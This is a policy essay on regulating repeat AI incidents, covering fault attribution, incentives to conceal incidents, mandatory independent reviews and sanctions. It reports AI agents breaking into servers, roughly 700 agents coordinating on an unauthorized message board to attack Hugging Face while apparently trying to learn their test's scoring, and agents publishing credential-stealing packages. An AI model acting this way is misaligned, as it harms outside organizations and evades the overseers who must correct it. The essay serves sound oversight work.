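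Experiments can often show what caused a failure. The regulator could run the same model with another deployer's instructions and tools, and run the original deployer's setup with a different model. If the failure recurs only with the same model, it belongs on the provider's record, and if it recurs only with the same setup, it belongs on the deployer's. If it appears only when the two are combined, it should usually go on both companies' records, since each can prevent it. The tests need many runs because a model may behave well by chance.

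Responsibility also depends on what each company knew. If a hospital hears that its provider's repair has failed and keeps using the tool as before, the hospital is partly at fault for the next incident.

| Situation | Provider's record | Deployer's record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model fails in normal use, and the deployer had no warning | Yes | No |
| The deployer's own instructions, data or permissions cause the failure | No | Yes |
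| The deployer ignores the provider's instructions or does not install a working fix | No | Yes |
| The provider's fix fails, and the deployer had no reason to doubt it | Yes | No |
| The deployer learns that the fix has failed and carries on as before | Yes | Yes |

A deployer's incident record should carry over when it switches to another provider's model. If the same kind of harm happens again with the new model, the most obvious common factor is the deployer's setup, so the deployer should have to explain why that isn't the cause. The old provider's failures should not count against the new provider.

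A deployer that rewrites an AI system's instructions is responsible for what the new instructions cause. If it trains the model further, it may become a provider under the AI Act, but Teichmann describes the threshold as a gray area. The regulator can assign an incident without settling that question. It can test the original model as well as the modified one, and if the original already has the fault, its provider should share the responsibility.

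Without a rule for corporate groups, a company could put each product in its own subsidiary so that each starts with a clean record. EU competition law treats a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as one "undertaking". Mondaq's *Conditions for qualifying as a serial cartel offender clarified* describes a ruling that the European Commission could treat the energy company Eni as a repeat infringer, although the earlier cartel decisions had not been addressed to it. But the Commission had to show that Eni and the subsidiary formed a single undertaking at the time of the first infringement, and give Eni a chance to defend itself. According to Ratner and Madiraju, American antitrust enforcers do not attribute violations to parent companies in this way.

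A parent company's record doesn't have to count against its subsidiary. The EU General Court's *Nec v Commission* (2021) concerns a cartel in capacitors, an electronic component, that included Tokin, a subsidiary of the Japanese company NEC. The Commission had already held NEC liable for fixing the prices of memory chips. It fined the two companies €5.036 million jointly, and fined NEC alone another €2.595 million for repeating the offence. The court explained that under earlier rulings, a company without a record cannot be made to share the part of a fine that punishes another company's record.

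If the systems of two subsidiaries fail in the same way, an AI regulator could count the second failure as a repeat incident against the parent that controls them both. A company that buys a faulty system should also take over its incident record, because otherwise selling the system would erase that record.

**A thousand failures in a day** should usually count as one incident, because the deployer had no chance to respond between the first failure and the last. The number of people affected still matters for how serious the incident is. In an example from the EDPB's guidelines, a hospital failed to remove staff members' access to files when they changed departments. Staff used the old access at least 16 times, but at least 20,000 patient files were exposed. The EDPB treats this as one breach and gives weight to the number of patients potentially affected. But if the deployer knows about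 a fault, or would have known with reasonable monitoring, and lets the system run for another week, the failures in that week should count as a repeat.

A failure that stays inside a test should not count. The purpose of testing is to find faults, and deployers would test less if each fault went on their record. But a failed test does give the deployer notice, so if it releases the system anyway, it can't later claim that the failure was a surprise.

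Tests that harm outsiders, as some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's did, should count in full against whoever ran them. LawAI similarly argues that weaker safeguards during an evaluation don't remove the duty to report, since the AI Act requires adversarial testing. If a partner's mistake connected the test to the internet, the incident should count against the partner too.

### A draft definition

These choices lead to the following definition. A later incident is a repeat if it meets all of these conditions:

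1. Both incidents caused serious harm to people or organizations outside the company, or could easily have done so. Breaking into a computer system or spending someone's money without permission always qualifies.
2. The regulator has confirmed both incidents after hearing from the company. An appeal does not suspend this, but if a court overturns a finding, the regulator must recalculate any penalty that relied on it.
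3. The incidents share a fault. The regulator presumes this if they caused the same kind of harm in similar circumstances, and the company can rebut the presumption.
4. The later incident happened within three years of the earlier one, and after the company had announced a fix or missed the deadline for one.
5. Both incidents belong on the same company's record, or on the records of companies under common control.

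Failures from the same fault count as one incident until the company announces a fix or the deadline passes. If the company knew or should have known about the fault and left the system running, failures after that point count as a repeat even without a deadline. Minor incidents count only under the rate rule.

Three invented records show how this would work.

Suppose a shop's chatbot holds 100 million conversations in six months and insults 12 customers. The allowed rate is one insult per 10 million conversations, which comes to 10, but the rate rule only applies from 19, so the 12 insults don't trigger it. In March, a faulty update also makes the chatbot give strangers the home addresses of 900 customers in one afternoon. The shop withdraws the update that evening and announces a fix a week later. In September, the chatbot reveals two more addresses. The 900 disclosures count as one incident,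 and the two in September count as a repeat. The smaller number may justify a milder response to the repeat. The shop wrote the software that looks up customers' details, so both incidents go on its record.

Suppose a diagnostic tool used by 40 hospitals misses a collapsed lung in January, on an X-ray from a particular brand of scanner. The provider sends out an update in February, but in April the tool makes the same mistake at another hospital with the same brand of scanner. Neither hospital had any warning and both followed the instructions, so the second miss counts as a repeat incident for the provider, and nothing goes on the hospitals' records. The provider then tells all 40 hospitals that the update has failed, but one of them continues to use the tool on that scanner without asking a doctor to check the results. If the tool misses another collapsed lung there, the incident goes on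 that hospital's record as well as the provider's.

A logistics company gives its software agent an administrator's password. During the company's test in January, the agent breaks into a dummy server. In May, during normal use, it breaks into a supplier's real server. The company switches to another provider's model and announces that this has solved the problem. In August the agent breaks into a second supplier's server. Tests show that both models do this only when they have the password. The January test does not count as an incident, though it means the company knew about the risk by May. The May incident goes on the records of the company and the first provider, and the August incident goes on the records of the company and the second provider, so only the company has a repeat incident.

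## Will deployers hide incidents if repeats are punished?

Many AI incidents stay unknown unless the company running the system looks for them. Anthropic found its four break-ins by searching its own test records, and the Australian government learned about the Medicare breach from an OpenAI email. A company that never searched would appear to have no incidents, so if a regulator raises penalties with the number of incidents reported, it will be hardest on the companies that search thoroughly and admit what they find.

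### When reporting is cheaper than hiding

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that a company will report an incident if the penalty after reporting is no higher than the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty for concealment. Suppose the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering a hidden incident and would then fine the company $1 million. The expected fine for hiding the incident is $200,000, so the company reports if the fine for a reported incident is $200,000 or less. At exactly $200,000, the regulator loses no deterrence, because the company expects to pay the same either way. The regulator also saves the cost of finding incidents that companies report themselves.

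Now suppose the fine for a reported incident is $100,000, and the company estimates a 50% chance of a second incident within the look-back period. The table gives its total expected fines for both incidents, assuming that the company takes the cheaper option the second time and that the regulator discovers a hidden first incident either before the second one happens or not at all.

| Fines for a repeat | Company reports the first incident | Company hides the first incident |
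| --- | --- | --- |
| Same as for a first incident | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Five times higher | $350,000 | $290,000 |
| Five times higher, with a $1 million cap | $200,000 | $260,000 |

Without escalation, the company reports its incidents. If the regulator multiplies all fines for repeats by five, including the fine for hiding a repeat, the company does better to hide the first incident, because reporting it would then cost $100,000 and also make the next incident a repeat.

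The cap changes which incidents the company hides. It now reports the first and hides the second, because reporting a repeat costs $500,000, while hiding it carries a 20% chance of a $1 million fine, or $200,000 on average. Laws usually cap fines, so this may be the more realistic case, and it is a problem for a regulator whose aim is to find repeats.

Without the cap, reporting the first incident is cheaper if:

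*r* < *ps* / (1 + (1 − *p*)*q*(*m* − 1))

Here *r* is the fine for a reported first incident, *s* is the fine for a hidden one, *p* is the chance of discovery, *q* is the chance of a second incident, and *m* is the factor by which the regulator multiplies fines for a repeat. In the example, the right-hand side is $200,000 / (1 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 4), so escalation lowers the highest fine at which the company would still report, from $200,000 to about $77,000.

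With a $100,000 fine, the company reports an incident only if it puts the chance of a second one below about 31%. Companies that expect to fail again, which a repeat rule is supposed to catch, therefore hide their incidents.

The condition also assumes that the company knows about the incident. A company can avoid the choice by not looking for incidents. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) describes a review that the brewer Coors paid for at its operations in Golden, Colorado. The review found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado sought more than $1 million in fines, although its officials would never have known about the emissions without the review. Other companies could easily conclude that they were better off not doing one.

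Injury records have a similar weakness, because employers keep them. The records of two former Massey mines omitted some injuries, and the cause may have been concealment or bad paperwork. Either way, a regulator that relies on employers' counts gives them a reason not to record injuries more completely.

### Aviation's limited protection

American aviation has a long-running system for getting people to report their own mistakes. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started it in 1975 after an airliner crash in Virginia killed 92 people. Pilots did not trust the FAA. Many had contributed to an earlier FAA study of near collisions and believed the agency had manipulated or left out their data. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names and does not tell the FAA who filed the reports, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

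Under NASA's aviation reporting program, one timely report at first protected everyone involved in an incident from punishment, with exceptions such as recklessness. NASA received more than 5,000 reports a year, more than double the 2,000 the program's designers had expected, according to Eisenbraun's *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1980). But the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, complained that the immunity had blocked 116 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. One airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have broken a rule. The congressman overseeing the FAA replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed because the agency did not check with NASA within 45 days.

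In 1979 the two sides compromised, and much of that compromise survives in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021). The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's license if:

- the violation was inadvertent,
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot was unfit to fly,
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years, and
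- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it.

The third condition is a repeat-offender rule based on the FAA's findings, not on reports. A pilot can send NASA a report every week without building up a record. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, the pilot's report prevents punishment once, but the finding then removes that protection for five years.

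Narrowing the immunity does not seem to have stopped people from reporting. The system now receives more than 10,000 reports a month, according to NASA's *CALLBACK* newsletter. Air traffic has also grown enormously, though, and more reports do not prove that reporting made flying safer. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a 2004 government audit that found the FAA and NASA had no formal national program for evaluating the system's effectiveness.

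The system would not transfer neatly to AI companies. It protects individuals, while a repeat rule for deployers targets organizations. Anonymity would be hard to preserve because few companies run a thousand agents at once, so a detailed report would identify the company. But an engineer who noticed a model behaving badly could use a confidential channel much as a pilot does, and those reports need not count against the employer.

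### The EPA's deal for companies

EPA's leniency policy is a closer model because it applies to companies. A pollution fine normally has one part based on the seriousness of the violation and another that takes back what the company gained by breaking the law. Under the current policy, EPA waives the first part if the company found the violation through a systematic audit and meets eight other conditions. If the company meets those eight conditions but found the violation some other way, EPA reduces the first part by 75%. EPA can still collect the company's gains in either case.

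The company must disclose the violation within 21 days of discovering it and normally correct it within 60. The violation counts as discovered once any employee has an objectively reasonable basis for believing it may have occurred, so managers cannot delay the deadline by ignoring a memo. The company must also act before anyone else does, and it gets no credit if a whistleblower has already reported the problem (EPA, 2000).

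EPA refuses the penalty discount for repeat violations. A violation counts as a repeat if the same or a closely related one occurred at the same site in the past three years, or if it is part of a pattern across the company's sites in the past five. An earlier violation counts even if the company disclosed it and received a discount. EPA argues that it should not waive penalties for companies that had clear notice of a problem and let it recur. That is reasonable, but it also means that disclosing a violation today raises the penalty for repeating it.

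In practice, EPA has rarely turned anyone away. About 28,000 facilities disclosed violations between 1995 and 2020, and the law firm Goldberg Segalla reports that under 1% failed the test for company-wide patterns. This figure leaves out companies that didn't disclose because they expected to fail.

What companies disclosed was mostly minor. Pfaff and colleagues compared self-disclosed violations with those that EPA found through ordinary enforcement:

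| Type of violation | Self-disclosed | Found by EPA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Everything else, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

The fines, before any discount, were also lower for the self-disclosed violations. Of the 600 violations in one batch, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to notify local authorities about batteries at 229 sites. If AI deployers behaved the same way, a regulator would receive many reports of minor incidents, such as rude chatbots, and few of serious ones, such as break-ins.

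The evidence on later behavior is more encouraging. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies which disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also inspected these companies less, and the improvement suggests that this was justified. However, an earlier version of the study found strong evidence of improvement at facilities with clean records but none at facilities with a history of problems. A voluntary report is therefore a good reason to trust a deployer the first time, but a much weaker one after several incidents.

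### What AI companies must report

AI companies already have some duties to report, with very different deadlines.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours |

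None of these duties applies to an organization that only uses someone else's model, such as a shop with a customer-service chatbot. A short deadline also achieves little if the law does not cover the incident, and California's law mostly covers incidents that involve physical harm.

The limits of the European reporting duty are also uncertain. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But according to LawAI, it did not report an incident in May 2026 in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. The Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal, but the break-in also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly during the incident. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement is the more natural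 reason OpenAI had to report. A future break-in that involved only internal models might therefore go unreported.

Even a complete set of California's incident reports would be a poor basis for a rule that punishes repeat incidents. A report only has to say briefly what happened and when, why the law covers it, and whether the developer was using the model internally. These details are rarely enough to judge whether two incidents share a fault. SB 53 does not let the state demand a technical investigation or a follow-up report, and LawAI recommends giving the state the power to demand both.

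### Evidence the deployer does not control

Outside evidence raises the chance that a hidden incident is discovered, which makes hiding more expensive. In the example with uncapped fines, raising that chance from 20% to just over 25% would be enough to restore the company's incentive to report its first incident.

Outsiders can easily observe some AI systems. School-bus cameras recorded Waymo's cars in Austin, and California police can now issue notices when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. Grok's users saw its posts immediately. Outside researchers exposed the edits OpenAI's agents made to the German wiki. Under a policy like EPA's, OpenAI would have lost its discount once the researchers told the regulator.

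Incidents inside a company are much harder for outsiders to see. A bank's customers cannot inspect the logs of its software agents, and the victim of a break-in may not know that an AI system was responsible. Employees are often the only witnesses, so whistleblower protection matters most in these cases. Such protection also pressures managers who are considering hiding an incident to report it quickly, because an employee could report it first.

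The chance of discovery will still be low for some incidents. Even without escalation, a company facing a 1% chance of discovery and a $1 million fine for concealment will report only if the fine for a reported incident is $10,000 or less.

### How to keep companies reporting

One remedy is a discount for prompt reports. In the example, the regulator could multiply the fine for a repeat by three if the company had reported the first incident and by five if the company had hidden it. Expected fines would then be $250,000 for reporting the first incident and $290,000 for hiding it, so the company would report. The discount could be modest here because the expected fines for the two options were already close.

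But a company can lose more than the fine. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists reputational, financial and legal reasons why a developer might avoid restricting a dangerous model, and the same reasons apply to not reporting incidents. A regulator can keep reports of near misses confidential, but it can't promise to leave a dangerous system running because the company was honest about it. The discount should therefore apply to fines, not safety restrictions, even though this makes some companies less willing to report.

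A heavier penalty for concealment can offset some of the incentive to hide incidents. Raising it from $1 million to just over $1.3 million would restore reporting in the example. Such penalties have many precedents. Kaplow and Shavell point to hit-and-run laws, which generally make it a crime for a driver not to report an accident, and Cruise lost its permits after allegedly misrepresenting a crash. But a penalty for hiding known incidents also gives companies another reason not to look for them. LawAI's proposed duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures would help, because a company that ignored its own logs would already be breaking the law.

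The most useful change is to count failures to correct an incident instead of counting reports. Under the draft definition in the previous section, an incident becomes a repeat only after the company has announced a fix or missed a deadline for one. A company that finds a hundred cases of one fault and repairs it can therefore report all hundred without being penalized for repeats. If it expects the repair to cut the chance of a second incident from 50% to 20%, reporting is cheaper than concealment even with the fivefold multiplier. A company that doubts it can fix the problem has less incentive to report, so the penalty for concealment is still necessary.

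The time limit for reporting should run from when the company knew, or should have known, about the incident. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency at least 29 days after its own security team recorded the Medicare breach. Under the EPA's 21-day limit, that would have been too late for a discount.

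## Which events should force an independent review?

A company that reports an incident promptly may still misjudge how big the problem is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff noticed the records behind the fourth break-in only while assembling material to share with METR, the outside evaluator, before METR's review had started.

An independent review is an examination by someone outside the company who has access to its records and systems. Regulators in several fields can already order one, for very different reasons.

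### Existing triggers

| Rule | Trigger | Reviewer | Who pays | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US nuclear regulator's action matrix | A reactor's safety performance stays degraded, degrades in several areas, or produces one finding of the highest severity | The regulator's inspectors, plus outside assessors of safety culture | Operator | A special inspection and closer oversight |
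| UK financial law | The regulator wants an expert report | A "skilled person" whom the regulator appoints or approves | Firm | The regulator decides whether to act |
| UK Online Safety Act | Ofcom wants to examine a possible breach or the risk of one | A skilled person, as above | Platform | Ofcom decides whether to act |
| EU Digital Services Act | The European Commission finds that a very large platform broke one of the extra duties for such platforms | An auditor named in the platform's action plan | Platform | The Commission judges the plan and can penalize a platform that does not carry it out |
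| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) orders | A company settles a privacy or data-security case | An outside assessor whom the company hires, often with the FTC's approval | Company | Regular reports, typically every two years for 20 years |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The calendar: every year from 2028 | An independent auditor | Presumably the developer | An audit of every large frontier developer, whatever its record |
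| EU AI Act | A provider's documents don't show whether its model complies, or the model may pose a systemic risk | The EU's AI Office, or experts whom the Commission appoints | Presumably the Commission | The Commission can require changes or restrict the model |

The nuclear rule comes closest to what a repeat-incident rule for AI would need. The matrix sorts reactors into columns by inspection findings and performance measurements, and each column has its own response. A reactor that reaches the fourth column gets a special inspection, which looks for weaknesses that the separate problems have in common. The regulator also expects the operator to bring in outsiders to assess its safety culture, meaning whether staff raise problems and managers act on them. One rule therefore covers persistent, widespread and severe problems, and operators know the response in advance. But the US regulator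 oversees fewer than a hundred working power reactors and stations inspectors at the plants, so it knows its operators better than an AI regulator will ever know its deployers.

British regulators have more freedom because they can ask for a report from a skilled person, usually an accounting, law or consulting firm, before anyone has proved a violation. Ofcom is required to get one only before it orders a platform to use particular technology to detect terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. In that case, the review protects the platform from a hasty order.

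The European platform audit and the FTC assessor's review both start after a case has ended, and a case can take years. That timing is reasonable for checking that a company keeps its promises, but much too late for finding out why an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers.

Illinois avoids the delay by requiring regular audits whether or not an incident has occurred. METR (2026) also favors periodic reviews of a whole company over reviews of single models. Regular audits will probably catch slow problems that never cause a dramatic incident, but an audit in January is of little use for a failure in March. The Illinois law also doesn't cover a shop or hospital that only uses someone else's model.

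The AI Act's power has a similar gap, because it covers general-purpose models and therefore their providers. The EU is still working out how to enforce its rules against AI systems. Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) supports much of the draft but recommends better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. Employees who talk to a reviewer would need the same protection.

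### When the regulator should have no choice

A mandatory trigger is useful because regulators often don't use optional powers, as the US mine regulator's record shows. But the mandatory list should be short and limited to events that are hard to dispute, because OSHA's first program for severe violators was so broad that its staff couldn't keep up.

**Recurrence after a certified fix** should force an independent review. A certified fix is one that a named executive has confirmed to the regulator in writing. If the same serious failure happens again, the company got the diagnosis, the repair or the testing wrong. Without an independent review, the people who made that mistake would be the ones looking for it, and they may look in the wrong place. For example, a second check of Waymo's software might have missed the remote assistant's mistake involving the school bus.

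When a company certifies a fix, it should include a forecast of how many incidents will still occur. Further incidents should trigger an independent review only if they exceed that forecast, because the regulator might learn nothing new from a review after a good but partial fix. Missing the regulator's deadline for a fix should also trigger a review.

A single very severe incident should also be enough to force a review, just as a single plane crash is enough for the NTSB to investigate. Severity is partly luck, though. The same fault can produce a near miss at one company and a disaster at another, and this trigger would lead to a review of only the second company. That is unfair, but the alternative is to rely on the company's own account of a disaster, and other triggers can deal with near misses.

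The threshold could be a death or serious injury, the loss of an essential service, or an attack on another organization that the company took more than a day to stop. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face would qualify, but the Medicare breach probably would not, because its direct effects were minor.

A company's engineers are also busiest during a severe incident. The Decoder reports that METR suggests splitting the investigation in two. A narrow first investigation would establish which models were involved, which safeguards were running and how the agents' reasoning developed. A full investigation would look for the cause in the model's training and assess whether the planned remedy would address it. This could take weeks or months. The regulator should order the company on the first day to preserve its records, whichever investigation follows.

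The last mandatory trigger is **a knowingly false report**. The regulator relies on the company's account to decide whether two incidents share a fault and whether a fix has worked. A company that lies about one incident may have lied about others, so the reviewer should also check its earlier reports. An honest correction must not trigger a review. Anthropic corrected its July account when it disclosed its fourth break-in, and a rule that punished this would discourage companies from doing the same.

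### When the regulator should decide

Late reports are a weaker sign of trouble than false ones. OpenAI's late and misaddressed email to the Australian agency could reflect anything from indifference to a careless search of the agency's website. If every late report triggered a review, a company that missed the deadline by a day would have a reason not to report at all. The regulator should ask for an explanation and order a review if the answer is poor or the company is repeatedly late.

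When the cause of a failure is unknown, nobody can be confident that a repair will work outside the cases it was tested on. Companies' explanations can also change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin about a letter to Congress in which Anthropic said the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later backed away from this claim, and its own assessment attributes the break-ins partly to the models' recklessness.

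Requiring a review whenever a company can't explain an incident could cover almost every incident, because nobody can fully explain most faults in large AI models. Outside reviewers may not find the cause either. Worse, the rule would punish honesty, since a company that admitted it didn't know the cause would get a review, while one with a confident but wrong explanation would not. I would require a review for an unexplained cause only when the incident was serious and the company wants to return the system to full service.

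Several failures can point to weak management even if no two are alike. Ofcom relied on that idea when it fined NTV for 20 assorted breaches, and it would also fit Grok's three episodes. No other trigger would catch a company that fixes each fault properly but keeps producing new ones. However, "weak management" is a matter of opinion. A company with 20 products will always have an assortment of failures, and an official who dislikes the company could use them as an excuse to go through its files. The regulator should have to name the weakness it suspects, such as releasing updates without testing them, and limit the review to that.

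An incident rate above a set level looks like a more objective trigger. Under the rate rule described earlier, a deployer exactly at the allowed rate has about a 0.5% chance of crossing the threshold by luck in any six months. With 100 such deployers, triggering reviews automatically would cause about one needless review a year, which is tolerable. The bigger problem is that the rate comes from the deployer's own counts of incidents and use, so the regulator should check those counts first.

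If the regulator decides against a review in any of these cases, it should publish its reasons. Otherwise an optional power can go unused for years before anyone notices.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the plants

Most of the reviewers in the table work for the company they review or are paid by it. An experiment in India tested how much that matters.

Since 1996, the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who take readings three times a year and report to the regulator. As safeguards, audit teams had to be recertified every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and could lose their certificates for false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

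Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years, with these changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than a proper audit would usually cost.
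- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings in unannounced visits, known as back-checks. Half of these took place within ten days of the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less attention than very low ones. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

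Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and Duflo and colleagues found that even the same firm reported more honestly when the plant had not chosen or paid it. Plants audited this way then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants. Those plants risked the most from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations.

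The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them produced the results. They think the parts depend on each other. Higher pay does little if nobody checks the readings, and back-checks are less effective if auditors can still win customers by being lenient.

It is also easier to re-measure a chimney's emissions than to check an opinion about an AI system. A second team could rerun a reviewer's tests and compare the failure rates, but two honest reviewers might well disagree about whether a company's management is to blame. Still, the Gujarat results are a strong reason not to let an AI deployer choose its reviewer. Gujarat's old rules on certification and rotation resemble the usual proposals for auditors, and they did not stop the false reports.

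### METR at OpenAI

AI companies have so far invited their own reviewers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the most thorough outside review of an AI incident to date. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the attack on Hugging Face.

The reviewers had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 records of agents' runs, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end, they had about 1,300 records and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They revised the report substantially after each return visit. If they had kept to the original schedule, they would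 have relied on a much smaller sample that OpenAI had chosen.

METR found that about 1,200 agents communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how their test was scored.

The two organizations had agreed that the review would not cover how training had produced this behavior, how OpenAI could correct it, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, how far the security breach extended, or what remedies the company planned. So the report explains what happened in great detail, but a regulator can't determine from it whether the same thing will happen again.

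METR's review also had practical limits. METR could not run the main model involved, because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off access even for its own researchers. METR also could not completely rule out that agents had altered some of the records. Many of the records were far too long for three people to read, so the team gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch these agents lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

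METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and METR could say whether the removals mattered. METR also admits to worrying that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This unusually candid admission is a good argument for compulsory reviews, because a reviewer with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

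### METR at Anthropic

The October 2026 review was much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human wishes. The METR team saw only the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it did neither.

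Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to be very dangerous. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made its monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. The reviewers did not have the underlying records, so they could judge Anthropic's argument but could not investigate whether the evidence behind it was complete.

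A few days earlier, Anthropic had announced better terms. It promised in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026).

In November, METR published an assessment based on much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement was more pointed than was possible in the October review.

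The deeper access came with a less complete review for readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The November review still covered far more evidence than the October one, which was complete but covered very little.

### What makes a reviewer independent?

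Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a sensible minimum but covers only part of the problem.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that the company can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those people. SE Gyges points out that financial auditors face much stricter rules, under which having lived with or dated someone at the client would normally be a conflict of interest.

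SE Gyges wrote this before Anthropic gave up its veto, and social ties are hard to avoid in such a small field. The point about authority is stronger. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, a company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can end the arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

In a compulsory review, the regulator should choose the reviewer, set the questions and decide when the work is finished. The reviewer should be able to ask for more records, since the first batch at OpenAI was too small. It should send the full report to the regulator and the company at the same time, and disclose its ties to the company, including free services. METR already promises to disclose any conflicts of interest it can't resolve.

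### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of reviewers

A review can cost more than the fine, which can again give companies a reason to hide incidents. In the earlier example, leaving aside later incidents, a company expected to pay $100,000 if it reported an incident and $200,000 if it hid one. If the regulator also orders a $150,000 review at the company's expense whenever it learns of an incident, reporting costs $250,000 and hiding costs $230,000 on average, so hiding becomes cheaper.

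A central pool like Gujarat's would solve this if all deployers paid into it according to how much they used AI. Careful companies would complain about paying for careless ones, so the regulator could recover the cost from any company that the review found to have broken the law. Small deployers also need smaller reviews. If 40 hospitals use the same faulty tool, one review of the provider may be enough.

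Some company secrets would help attackers or competitors. METR reports that Anthropic said it made its November redactions to avoid speeding up other AI developers. Such concerns justify withholding information from the public but not from the regulator, which can read the full report under a duty of confidentiality and publish a shorter version. METR's right to say whether a redaction affected its conclusions would be worth copying, because it helps readers judge how far to trust what is left.

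The shortage of reviewers is the most serious practical objection. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a regulator would find few experienced reviewers who have never worked with a large AI company. Randomly assigning auditors worked in Gujarat because dozens of audit firms took part.

The workload may be more manageable than it sounds. The Hugging Face review took three people six days on site, or 18 person-days. Reviewing all 19 cases on OpenAI's list the same way would take 342 person-days, about a year and a half of work for one person, and most of those cases were far simpler. Finding root causes would take much longer, which is another reason to reserve full investigations for the mandatory triggers. In other cases, less specialized firms could do the first examination, and the regulator's own experts could repeat a random fifth of the tests,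 as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

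## How should sanctions rise, and how should they come down again?

The measures below form only a loose ladder, because a regulator should decide how to make people safe separately from whether to punish the company. A deployer might face an operating restriction today and a fine in six months, or a restriction and no fine.

### A ladder for AI deployers

| Measure | Purpose | Who orders it | What leads to it | How fast |
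| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warning with a correction plan | Get the fault fixed | Case officer | A first serious incident, or minor ones above the allowed rate | Within a week of confirming the incident |
| Published finding | Alert users and other deployers | Senior official | A repeat incident or a missed deadline | Within 30 days |
| Fine | Take away the gain from breaking the law, and deter | A panel that did not investigate the case | A proven violation | Within six months |
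| Operating restriction | Limit the danger during repairs | Senior official | A repeat incident, or a fault that the deployer has not contained | Same day |
| Ordered review | Find out what went wrong | Senior official | A failed fix, a very severe incident or a false report | Reviewer starts within two weeks |
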